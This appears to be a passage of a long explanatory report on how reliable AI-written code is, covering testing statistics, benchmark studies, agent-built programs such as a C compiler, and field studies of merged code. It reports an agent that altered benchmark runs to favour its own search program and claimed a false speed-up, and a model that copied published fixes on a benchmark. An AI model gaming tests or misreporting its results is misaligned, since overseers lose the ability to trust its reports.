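The most common reply to these arguments is that testers usually know something about a program before they test it. The 48 AI-written programs are an example, if they are a fair sample of what agents write for that task. Before any further testing, a program picked from this group has a 56% chance of being one that never failed in a million inputs, and an average failure probability of 387 per million. Suppose it passes 1,000 more tests. The worst program would almost certainly have failed at least one of them, and the middling programs would each have had about a one-in-three chance of doing so. The average failure probability therefore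 falls to about 130 per million. The zero-failure bound for all 1,200 tests is 2,500 per million, so knowing about similar programs has helped a great deal.

But that knowledge comes from one specification, which involves no load, timing or other systems. Expert judgement is also a weak source for very rare failures. Driscoll estimates that a typical designer of critical systems has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with them after 20 years. If a designer has never seen an event in 5,000 hours, the zero-failure bound shows only that it happens less than about six times per 10,000 hours.

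Conservative Bayesian methods try to use prior evidence without pretending to know too much. In one simple version, an assessor states only the probability θ that the program has no faults at all. For the remaining 1 − θ, the calculation assumes whatever failure probability makes the result worst, given that n tests have passed. This turns out to be close to 1/n, because a much larger value would probably have produced a failure and a much smaller one would do little harm. When θ is large, the chance that the next demand fails is then at most about

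(1 − θ) / (e·θ·n)

where e is 2.718.

Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound applies similar reasoning to each fault separately, and allows failures during testing as long as engineers repair the faults. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* restates the derivation. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the chance that it survives T tests and causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. This is largest when λ is 1/(T + 1), and is always below 1/(eT). With N faults at the start, the failure probability after T tests is therefore below N/(eT), whatever the faults' individual failure rates. The bound assumes that the operational profile stays the same, testers notice every failure, and repairs are immediate and don't affect other faults. The tester also needs an estimate of N.

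The methods give the following results after 10,000 tests. The first row is a limit on p at 95% confidence. Each of the other rows is either the chance that the next demand fails or a limit on that chance.

| Method | Further evidence or assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-failure bound | None | 0.0003 |
| Bayes' rule | Every p equally likely at first | 0.0001 |
| Conservative Bayesian | 50% sure that there are no faults | 0.00003 |
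| Conservative Bayesian | 90% sure that there are no faults | 0.000004 |
| Worst-case bound | 20 faults at first, each repaired when it causes a failure | 0.0007 |

All five results shrink in inverse proportion to the number of tests. Prior evidence changes the starting point, sometimes by a factor of 75, but not the rate at which further tests reduce the result. To conclude from 10,000 passed tests that the failure rate is one in a billion, an assessor using the conservative method would have to be 99.997% sure beforehand that the program had no faults. Nearly all the support for the conclusion would then come from whatever justified that belief, such as a mathematical proof, so Butler and Finelli's objection to relying on tests still stands.

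A change of profile can also weaken the worst-case bound. In Bishop's example, a tiny program has two branches of equal length, and 99% of tests take the same branch. If real use splits evenly between them, the bound becomes 17 times weaker. In the records of a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled switch, reliability dropped suddenly after about five weeks of use. Bishop suggests this might be when the product moved from field trials to full operation.

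### Counting what has appeared only once

A tester can learn more from a run of passed tests than the number of passes by recording what the program did in each one, such as which path it took through the code. If the latest tests keep showing new behaviour, the program probably has other behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts a number on this. The chance that the next test shows a behaviour not yet seen is approximately

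(number of behaviours seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

The chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once so far, divided by the number of tests. If a behaviour has probability q of appearing in each test, the chance that n tests miss it and the next one shows it is q(1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one of n tests shows it is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing this by n gives almost the same expression. This holds for every behaviour, so it also holds when the chances are added up across all behaviours. If 10,000 tests take 340 different paths and 12 of those appear only once, the chance that the next test takes a new path is about 0.12%.

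This is useful because it needs neither a list of possible behaviours nor an oracle. But it doesn't measure failure, since a new path may work and a familiar one may fail when the state is different, as the leaking service does when its connection pool is empty. The answer also depends on what the tester counts as a behaviour. If the tester recorded the number of free connections as well as the path, the leak would show up long before the service hung.

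The estimate applies only to further tests from the same source. If conditions change, a behaviour that had probability zero in all earlier tests can become certain. In the two weeks before Google's outage of June 2025, a tester watching Service Control's ordinary requests could have seen the same paths billions of times and very few new ones. The estimate would have been close to zero just before a policy with blank fields arrived and triggered the outage.

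### When the code keeps changing

Suppose a service handles a million demands a day. With one release a week, each version handles seven million demands, and if none fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.4 per million. With ten releases a day, each version handles only 100,000 demands and the bound is 30 per million, about 70 times weaker. The service may be just as reliable on the faster schedule, but no version runs long enough to show it.

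Treating each release as a new program is too strict, because most changes affect only part of what the software does. If a change can affect only a share s of demands, it can raise the failure probability by at most s. A change to a page that receives 0.01% of requests can therefore add at most 0.01 percentage points, but 100 such changes a week could together add as much as 1 percentage point. Driscoll's Fortran example shows that it can be hard to know what a change affects.

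The team can then aim new tests at the changed part. If the change affects one demand in 1,000, 3,000 passed tests drawn from the affected demands put an upper bound of about one in a million on the added failure probability. Sampling from all demands would take about three million tests to include that many affected ones. Coding agents could help by writing test generators as quickly as they write changes, although each generator still needs an oracle and a realistic model of how the software is used.

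Writing code faster can also increase the number of failures in the long run. If engineers repair every fault the first time it causes a failure, each fault causes at most one failure, so over many years failures cannot occur faster than new faults enter the code. A team that uses agents to write twice as much code, with as many faults per line as before, could eventually see twice as many failures a year. The extra failures from frequently triggered faults would appear within days, but those from faults like the rarest in Adams's data might not appear while the software is still in use.

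## How does AI-written code behave when tests go beyond typical cases?

Ron and colleagues exposed rare faults in AI-written programs by running many more tests of the same kind. Several other teams take AI-written code that has passed its tests, write new tests for cases the old ones missed, and count how much of the code still passes.

In 2023, EvalPlus expanded the tests for short programming exercises about 80-fold and showed that many solutions accepted under the original tests were wrong. Recent studies use SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. An agent gets the report and the project's code and submits a patch, which is run against hidden tests. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may pass some incorrect patches or fail some correct ones.

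### The same patches under harder tests

In *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), new tests rejected about 20% of the AI-written patches (2,184 of 11,041) that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks that people had screened for quality. The patches came from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. GPT-5 first wrote new tests for each task, including tests for relevant lines that no existing test had run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed those tests, and more tests to catch them.

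In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password. Twenty-five patches passed that test but fail if the password in the settings is a number, because they don't convert it to text.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the same 500 tasks. For each of the 425 patches that passed, an AI auditor tried to write a test that the developers' own fix would pass and the patch would fail. It succeeded for 134 of them.

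| Agent or model | Original tests | Harder tests | Share of passing patches rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 21% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 16% |
| EPAM's agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 58.2% | 32% |

The auditor looked for a weakness in each Opus 4.8 patch individually, while the other agents all faced the same new tests. The last row therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 writes worse code than the older models.

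Harder tests can also reject correct code. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 sets required a detail of the developers' fix that a correct patch need not share. They corrected these sets before calculating the figures above. If the 53 tasks are left out, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15%. Ma and colleagues' audit counts any difference from the developers' fix against the patch, so its 32% may include choices that the original report left open.

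These percentages estimate how many patches contain a fault that the original tests missed. They are not probabilities of failure on demand, because the new tests don't reflect how often each input occurs in use. A numeric password might turn up in one installation in ten thousand, or never. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed edge conditions. Some of these faults would probably cause trouble within days of release, and others might stay latent for years.

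Running more of the code exposed surprisingly few additional wrong patches. GPT-5's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the lines that had not yet run raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. Tests can run every line and still miss a fault, as they did with the leaking connection pool. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports a similar result for code by five language models. Test suites built to the usual coverage criteria found at most about 30% of the faults, even with inputs that triggered the faults and a description of what the program should do. A test can trigger a fault and still miss it if the test expects the wrong answer.

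Some faults are in changes that nobody asked for. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly wrong were wrong because of faulty changes beyond those in the developers' fix. Tests written for the requested change are unlikely to check these.

### Scores near 100%

Current models pass nearly all the ordinary tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 642 larger tasks in several programming languages. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 99.1%, Kimi K3 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Even the weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%.

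At the end of 2025, the best score on the original version was 45.9%. Part of the rise comes from repairs to the benchmark by Dan and colleagues, who corrected or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the hidden tests required something the instructions didn't mention, so a correct solution could fail. Other defects had inflated scores. One leading model had copied the published fix from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks when it could not reach the site.

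The repairs did not make the tests much harder. The engineers dropped 33 tasks because their tests left part of the change unchecked, and strengthened the tests of only one. In one dropped task, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed. Dropping these tasks removed some of the weakest tests, but a score of 99.4% is still little evidence of how the code handles edge cases.

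A difficult task can have weak tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on the easier Verified set. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra may well do better under such tests than the 2025 agents did, but their scores on V2 aren't enough to tell.

None of these benchmarks tests the patched software under heavy traffic or with failing dependencies. Evidence on those conditions comes from separate, mostly smaller studies.

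### Large inputs and running time

A test with 1,000 records won't show a difference between two programs that each process them in a millisecond, even if their running times grow at different rates. With a million records, a program whose running time grows in proportion to the number of records would need one second, while one whose running time grows with the square of that number would need almost 17 minutes.

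Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, looked for such differences in 1,000 tasks in which a model translates a short program between C++, Java and Python. They had GPT-4o write small programs that generate large inputs. They ran each input through reference versions in all three languages and discarded any that caused a crash or gave differing answers. They kept the five slowest inputs and the five that used the most memory, and showed GPT-4o the best generators as examples for the next round. After up to five rounds, the new tests took 8.9 times as long to run as the original ones and used 3.4 times as much memory.

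Across 28 models, 23.5% of the correct translations took more than twice as long to run as the best translation of the same program, or used substantially more memory. In one example, GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama-34B each translated a method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both translations took 0.02 seconds on small tests. With numbers around two billion, GPT-4o-mini's translation still took 0.02 seconds, but CodeLlama-34B's took 11.2 seconds. CodeLlama-34B had moved one operation outside a loop, which left the answers correct but removed the step that made the method fast.

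CodeLlama is an old model, but more accurate models did not reliably write faster code. Claude 4 with extended reasoning had the highest share of correct translations, 95.5%, but its code ran at only middling speed. The study includes no models newer than the Claude 4 generation.

Gong and colleagues chose only tasks on which translations differed in speed or memory use, and they compared each translation with the best of about 23 others, so the 23.5% is not a rate for AI-written code in general. A translation that takes twice as long may do no harm, though a 500-fold slowdown would exceed most time limits.

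Many other performance tests are too light to show these differences. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks, each with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. They ran both solutions 30 times and found a statistically reliable speed-up in only 94 tasks, about 6%. They then studied 308 of the remaining tasks by hand. In 99, the "faster" solution had no meaningful improvement. In the other 209, it had a change that should help, but the test inputs were too small to show it. When they tried heavier tests written by AI models on 1,345 tasks, they found a reliable difference in about a quarter of them.

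Le and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Islam and others that compared human and AI solutions to 298 programming exercises, all of which the study's 20 models had solved. The human reference solutions took 74 milliseconds on average, and the models' solutions took from 76 (DeepSeek-V3) to 148 (GPT-4 Turbo). The best models' code was about as fast as the human code in these tests, but runs this short may reveal little about how either would perform with a million records.

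### Timing

If two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) each take ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. Each run of an ordinary test covers only the order that happens to occur.

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 small problems based on a textbook about concurrent programming. It checked the Java programs they wrote with Java PathFinder, which systematically explores the possible orders in which threads can run, up to a set limit. On the first attempt, GPT-5 passed 77.4% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.1 67.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 66.1% and GPT-4o 60.0%.

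Fewer than half of the failures were timing faults. Of Claude's 37 failures, 12 (about one program in ten) were deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever, or data races, in which threads use the same data without coordination. The checker reported 11 such faults for Gemini and eight for GPT-5. Claude's other 25 failures were 15 runs that the checker could not complete, nine uncaught exceptions, and one program that did not compile.

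Some of the deadlocks may be milder than a typical deadlock. In the example Huang and colleagues print, the two stuck threads are idle workers waiting for their next task, apparently because the program never shut down its pool of workers. This would be normal in a server that keeps one pool running all the time, but it would be a leak in a server that opens a new pool for every request.

The checker also misses faults, because it detects deadlocks, races and crashes but not wrong answers. Huang and colleagues read 115 of the programs that had passed and found nine of them wrong. They didn't run ordinary tests on the programs first, so the study can't show how many of these faults such tests would have caught.

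These problems also explicitly required a concurrent program. In everyday work, a request to add seat booking to a website may not mention that two people could try to book the same seat at the same time. A model that handles textbook concurrency problems well could still overlook this possibility, and CONCUR doesn't test whether it does.

### Failing dependencies and limited resources

In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 200 systems, each made up of several small services. The agents used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers sent a steady stream of requests to each system, injected 13 types of fault that occur in production, and searched the logs for explicit evidence of each fault. Depending on the model, the logs showed what had gone wrong in only 5% to 14% of cases.

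The systems did write logs, but the logs rarely identified what had failed. Tao and colleagues then gave the agents written guidance based on about 200 real code changes by developers. GPT-5.5 improved by 8.7 percentage points and the other two models by less than three, but no model scored above 16.5%.

This measures logging, not whether the services kept working. A service that recovered by retrying and logged nothing would score as badly as one that silently lost requests. Tao and colleagues also did not test human-written systems with the same faults. Poor logs would still make latent faults harder to repair. If the leaking service logged only that a query had failed, an engineer could restart it many times without learning that each failed query had leaked a connection.

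There is less evidence on limited resources. In a manual review of 327 inefficient translations, Gong and colleagues attributed 21.7% to poor resource management. They measured how much memory each program used, but not what happened when memory ran out. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code written by seven models, and lists missing boundary checks and unsafe assumptions about memory among the recurring causes. It doesn't cover programs that finished but gave a wrong answer, which are the most likely to go unnoticed.

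### What static analysis can add

Comparisons of human and AI-written code often rely on static analysis, which examines source code without running it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) used this method on more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people and by three models (ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder). The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more unused code, leftover debugging code and high-risk security weaknesses. The human code had more problems that make software hard to maintain.

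Static analysis suits code that rarely runs because it can check paths that no test has taken. Yuan and colleagues' tool Aspirator found empty error handlers this way, and a similar tool could detect the path on which the leaking service fails to return a connection.

But source code doesn't show how often a path runs in use, or how much traffic the program will get. A limit of 200 features, like Cloudflare's, is not a defect while the list has only 60. Static analysis also usually can't detect when a well-formed program computes the wrong thing. A count of warnings is therefore a poor guide to failure rates. Much of what Cotroneo and colleagues found in AI-written code, such as unused code, would never cause a failure, but a single missing time limit could stop a whole service.

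### Large programs written by agents

Agents have also written whole programs that would once have taken specialists months or years, and outsiders have tested a few of them. The most informative case is a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude in early 2026. Compilers translate source code into a form a computer can run. Their worst faults are silent ones, where the translated program runs but does something different from the original.

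Regehr (2026), whose research group developed Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs to test compilers, describes how people used them to test this compiler. In the first tests, posted on the project's GitHub page, the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and had OpenAI's Codex repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and none of about 200,000 Csmith programs. By the zero-failure bound, the failure rate for each tool's programs was then below about 15 per million. The Csmith failures disappeared even though Regehr had used only YARPGen to find the bugs, so the same few faults probably caused both sets of failures. The repairs are in Regehr's own copy of the compiler.

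One of the 11 faults affected division. The compiler handled certain whole numbers as if they could never exceed 2,147,483,647, although their type allows values up to about twice that. Programs with smaller numbers worked correctly, so the fault could go unnoticed for a long time in ordinary use. Random test programs failed so often because large numbers and odd mixtures of number types are much more common in them than in code that people write.

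Regehr thinks the faults were mostly basic, the kind a programmer might make without reading the C standard carefully, and doubts that the group ever found similar ones in GCC, a widely used compiler. But human-written compilers also did badly in such tests. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported more than 325 bugs over three years of testing with Csmith. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

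The 200,000 clean programs are evidence for the repaired compiler only on the parts of C that each tool generates. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that when Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, another major compiler project, other methods found many more. Csmith had run out of bugs it could trigger.

Speed can depend just as much on the choice of tests. *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes FRE, a pattern-based text search program that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol developed over a month with almost no supervision. The agent reported that FRE was 1.4 times as fast as the standard Rust library on a large set of benchmarks. On a second set that the agent had not worked with, FRE was ten times slower than the library, and some searches took too long to be worth waiting for. After the developer told the agent that it would also face a hidden set of benchmarks, the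 gap on the second set fell to 2.4 times.

The original claim was also wrong. The agent had changed how the benchmarks ran in a way that favoured FRE, and once this was corrected, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library. The searches that never finished are the more serious problem for a user, because a program could run well for years until someone enters a pattern that triggers one.

Some agent-written programs fail much simpler tests. *building sqlite with a small swarm* describes a database engine modelled on SQLite, with about 19,000 lines of code written by Claude, Codex and Gemini. The engine passed all 282 of its AI-written tests, but the developer didn't try SQLite's official tests, expecting it to fail them. A commenter on the post reported that joining a missing value to "hello" gave "NULLhello", when the result should also be missing, and that checking whether a missing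 value was greater than 5 crashed the engine. Missing values are common in real databases, so these faults would not have stayed latent for long.

Good tests also need to be run to catch failures. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* examines an AI-written version of another database, PostgreSQL. The new project didn't run PostgreSQL's separate set of tests for transactions that overlap in time by default. Its public code also had no automatic testing of each change, so later changes could break something that had passed before.

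### From these tests to production

Most of the code in these studies is much smaller than the systems in the incident records. According to Ma and colleagues, the average fix in SWE-bench Verified changes two functions and 14 lines. Contest-style problems are smaller still, and usually start from the same state every time. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) chose such problems for *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* because the problems have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, which makes failures easy to compare. Production software has neither advantage and must also handle traffic, stored data and other systems, so a test of a single function would not have found the overload at Microsoft.

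Vague instructions matter too. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal description of what each fix had to do, its score on the original tests rose from 85% to about 95%. Some of the gain came because the description identified which functions to change. But much of the model's difficulty seems to have been in working out what the software should do, which typical requests don't specify for rare conditions.

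Finding the faults may also be harder for agents than repairing them. Codex repaired the compiler with only short failing examples and two good compilers for comparison as guidance. A team that already has strong tests could therefore get much better results from the same model than these studies suggest.

The models in these studies are dated. Yu and colleagues tested agents from 2025, the newest model in CONCUR is Gemini 3 Pro, and even Opus 4.8 is older than the models that now solve nearly all of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The exact failure rates in the studies probably don't apply to code that agents write today. But the gap between results on ordinary and harder tests may persist, since it appeared with models from 2023, 2025 and 2026, although the harder tests also improved over that time.

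The studies of SWE-bench can't show whether people would do better than AI. A new test counts only if the developers' own fix passes it, so the human score is always 100%. A fair comparison would give the same reports to developers who had never seen the fix and run their patches through the same harder tests. Dan and colleagues came close to this when they had engineers solve each task that had revised instructions, working only from the text, but they used the results to check the tasks, not to measure how often people leave faults behind.

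## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged?

Field studies can compare agents' code with people's code, which the SWE-bench studies could not do. They track changes that both have made to real projects, for weeks or months after the merge. But they mostly rely on a project's version history, which records edits rather than failures, so a fault shows up only after somebody has run into it, noticed it and changed the code.

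### Reverts, fixes and edits

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, collected 37,623 pull requests to public GitHub projects from December 2024 to July 2025. Five AI agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. Kraishan then searched the 90 days after each merge for reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for follow-up fixes by listing later bug-fixing pull requests that edited at least one of the same files within 30 days. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify whether each one fixed a problem the original change had introduced. A human check of 60 positive classifications agreed with 54 of them.

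Two other teams tracked individual lines of code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects until the end of 2025 and recorded when anyone first changed or deleted each one. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines in much the same way in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, and also classified the reason for each change.

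| Study | Follow-up | Event | AI-written | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kraishan | 90 days | Revert of a pull request | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | Verified fix to a pull request | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | At least 5 months | Any change to a line | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Xia and Miller | 180 days | Bug fix that changes a line | 4.0% | 2.7% |

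The low revert rate for Codex is limited evidence that its code is safer. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. If Codex's users tended to work on projects that rarely revert anything, Codex would look safer than it is. Kraishan also identified reverts by the wording of commit messages on each pull request's most-changed file. This method can count the reversal of someone else's change to a frequently edited file, and it misses repairs that weren't labelled as reverts. The revert rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from the rate for people.

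Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same projects over the same period, which removes much of this problem. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). But a fix is ambiguous evidence, because it suggests both that the original change contained a fault and that the fault is now gone. The same agent opened about 70% of the fixes to agents' changes, and half of the 30-day total came in the first week. Part of the gap could exist because agents' users repair problems sooner. If people took two months to repair the same faults, the study would count fewer faults in their changes, because those repairs would fall outside the 30-day window.

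Xia and Miller's longer follow-up makes that explanation less likely to account for the whole gap. After adjusting for project and file type, they found that AI-written lines needed corrective changes at a 49% higher rate (confidence interval 5% to 112%). The gap opened in the first few weeks and then stayed roughly constant, which suggests that many of the additional faults surfaced quickly. However, a formal comparison found no clear difference between the periods before and after day 21.

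This result also depends on how researchers decide which changes are bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the designs of five such studies to its own data. Bug fixes appeared 32% rarer in AI-written code than in human-written code when changes were classified by keywords in commit messages, but 37% more common when language models classified them. Neither difference was statistically significant. After correcting for the models' mistakes, the paper estimated that about one in four changes fixed a bug, whether a human or an AI had written the original code.

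### Why the survival results disagree

*Will It Survive?* found that people changed AI-written lines later than human-written ones, but only when every pull request had equal weight. When every line had equal weight instead, a few very large pull requests dominated the result, and the difference was no longer significant. One pull request contained about 42% of all the lines written by the coding agent Devin.

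Lines in the same project are also not independent, since one commit can change thousands of them. Rahman and colleagues found that treating lines as independent made their confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow. Under that assumption, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When the team accounted for lines sharing a project, only three analyses showed this, about as many as chance would produce. Comparisons within projects are fairer, but only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, too few to detect a difference smaller than roughly threefold.

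Even a perfect measurement of how long code survives would reveal little about latent faults. Rahman and colleagues point out that code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. They checked whether bug fixes made up an unusually large share of the later changes to AI-written code, and found no sign that they did. But this check covers only faults that somebody found by the end of 2025. Code that handles a rare error may survive longest because it hardly ever runs.

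Researchers can also look for faults before anyone repairs them. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined Python changes for potential breaking changes, such as removing a function or renaming a parameter that other code may use. It found at least one in 3.45% of the files that agents changed and 7.40% of those that people changed. For new features, the rate was 2.89% for agents and 7.74% for people, but for restructuring existing code it was 6.72% for agents and 4.36% for people.

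Breaking changes are often deliberate, and Ferdous and colleagues didn't check whether any caused a failure. But a breaking change can easily create a latent fault. Python usually raises an error about a missing function only when it runs a line that calls the function. If that line is in a routine for restoring a damaged database, the program can work for years after someone removes the function.

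*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, also in Python projects. Agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences were not significant. Together, the open-source studies don't support a large difference in either direction for faults that surface within months. The best evidence against agents is the higher rate of early bug fixes, and even that depends on the method.

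### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the longest record from a single company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Monthly pull requests opened per active developer rose from about 21 in early 2025 to about 44 by April 2026, when around 90% of all pull requests carried the company's AI label.

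The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, since developers would probably have quickly reverted a change that broke the product for most users.

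Customers are affected by the total number of failures, which can rise even when the share of pull requests that fail is stable. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, so the number of reverts would have roughly tripled even if their share had stayed exactly the same.

Rapid growth also makes slow faults look rarer. Suppose a type of fault takes six months to cause trouble, and the volume of changes doubles in that time. The resulting reverts are then counted among twice as many pull requests as when the faults entered the code, so their share is half what it would be at a constant volume. For faults that take a year, the reduction would be even greater. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

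Meanwhile, people examined less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. This could matter because Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged a larger share of changes without review. An increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with roughly 6% more relative maintenance. Projects that skip review probably differ in other ways too, so review may explain only part of the difference.

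### What 90 days can miss

If a fault's trigger comes up at random, on average once every T days, the chance that it comes up at least once within 90 days is

1 − e^(−90/T)

The same formula works for other periods:

| Average time between triggers | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| One month | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
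| One year | 8% | 22% | 63% |
| Ten years | 0.8% | 2.4% | 10% |

A 90-day study therefore detects most faults that are triggered once a month on average, and hardly any that are triggered once every ten years. Suppose people and agents each introduce 100 of the monthly faults, but people introduce 100 of the ten-year faults and agents introduce 200. After 90 days, about 97 of the people's faults and 100 of the agents' faults will have caused a failure. No realistic study would detect a difference that small, even though the agents introduced twice as many of the rare faults.

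These numbers are for one installation. Across 1,000 installations, a trigger that occurs once every ten years comes up about 25 times in 90 days. A popular open-source library may therefore get a lot of exposure to rare conditions quickly, while an internal tool at one company gets very little. The version history doesn't show this difference because it doesn't record how much the code was used.

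For a failure to appear in the data, someone must also notice it, trace it to a particular change and respond in a way that the researchers count. The fault behind the Microsoft 365 outage took more than 90 days to surface, and engineers fixed it with a new update instead of a revert. A study that counted only reverts within 90 days would have classed the July change as a success.

### Surveys and vendors' data

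Some surveys cover failures in production, which version histories leave out. DORA, a long-running Google research programme, surveys software professionals about how quickly they deliver changes and how often those changes cause problems. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. In the 2025 report, AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability.

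DORA's stability measures include the share of releases that need urgent repair, which makes them more relevant here than counts of edited lines. But respondents estimate these figures for a whole team's work, and usually can't separate AI-written code from the rest. A team under pressure might adopt AI, release more often and test less at the same time. Larger changes may also reduce stability, since they are usually harder to review and test. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Comparing AI users with non-users is also becoming difficult, since AI adoption in the 2025 survey was 90%.

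Companies that sell software tools also publish figures, and their results can depend on what they count. Ferdous and colleagues cite a study by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. The study examined 470 open-source pull requests and found 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones as in the others. It counted issues identified in review, many of which might never cause a failure.

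Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 on data from more than 10,000 developers. Higher AI adoption was associated with 9% more bugs per developer, but developers on teams with high adoption also merged 98% more pull requests. At face value, this means about 45% fewer bugs per pull request, so AI adoption appears to increase or reduce bugs depending on which rate is used.

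Surveys by companies that sell monitoring or debugging tools, such as New Relic and Undo, need similar care, because these companies gain customers when managers worry about failures in production. A manager who links an outage to AI may mean that an agent wrote the faulty line, that an engineer had asked a chatbot for advice, or just that the team uses AI. Few respondents will have traced the failure to a line and checked whether AI wrote it. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what caused the outages, though they give a decent idea of what managers worry about.

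### Outages that people blamed on AI

This ambiguity was central to the dispute over Amazon's outages in March 2026. Amazon's shopping site was down for several hours that month after a faulty software release. The *Financial Times* reported that an internal briefing note described a recent trend of serious incidents and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal document.

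Both accounts could be largely true. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if no AI system wrote the code. An incident database would include this case if it used the broad definition rather than the narrow one. Neither account gives a failure rate. If AI had assisted with most of Amazon's changes in that period, most outages would involve an AI-assisted change even if AI did not affect the risk of failure.

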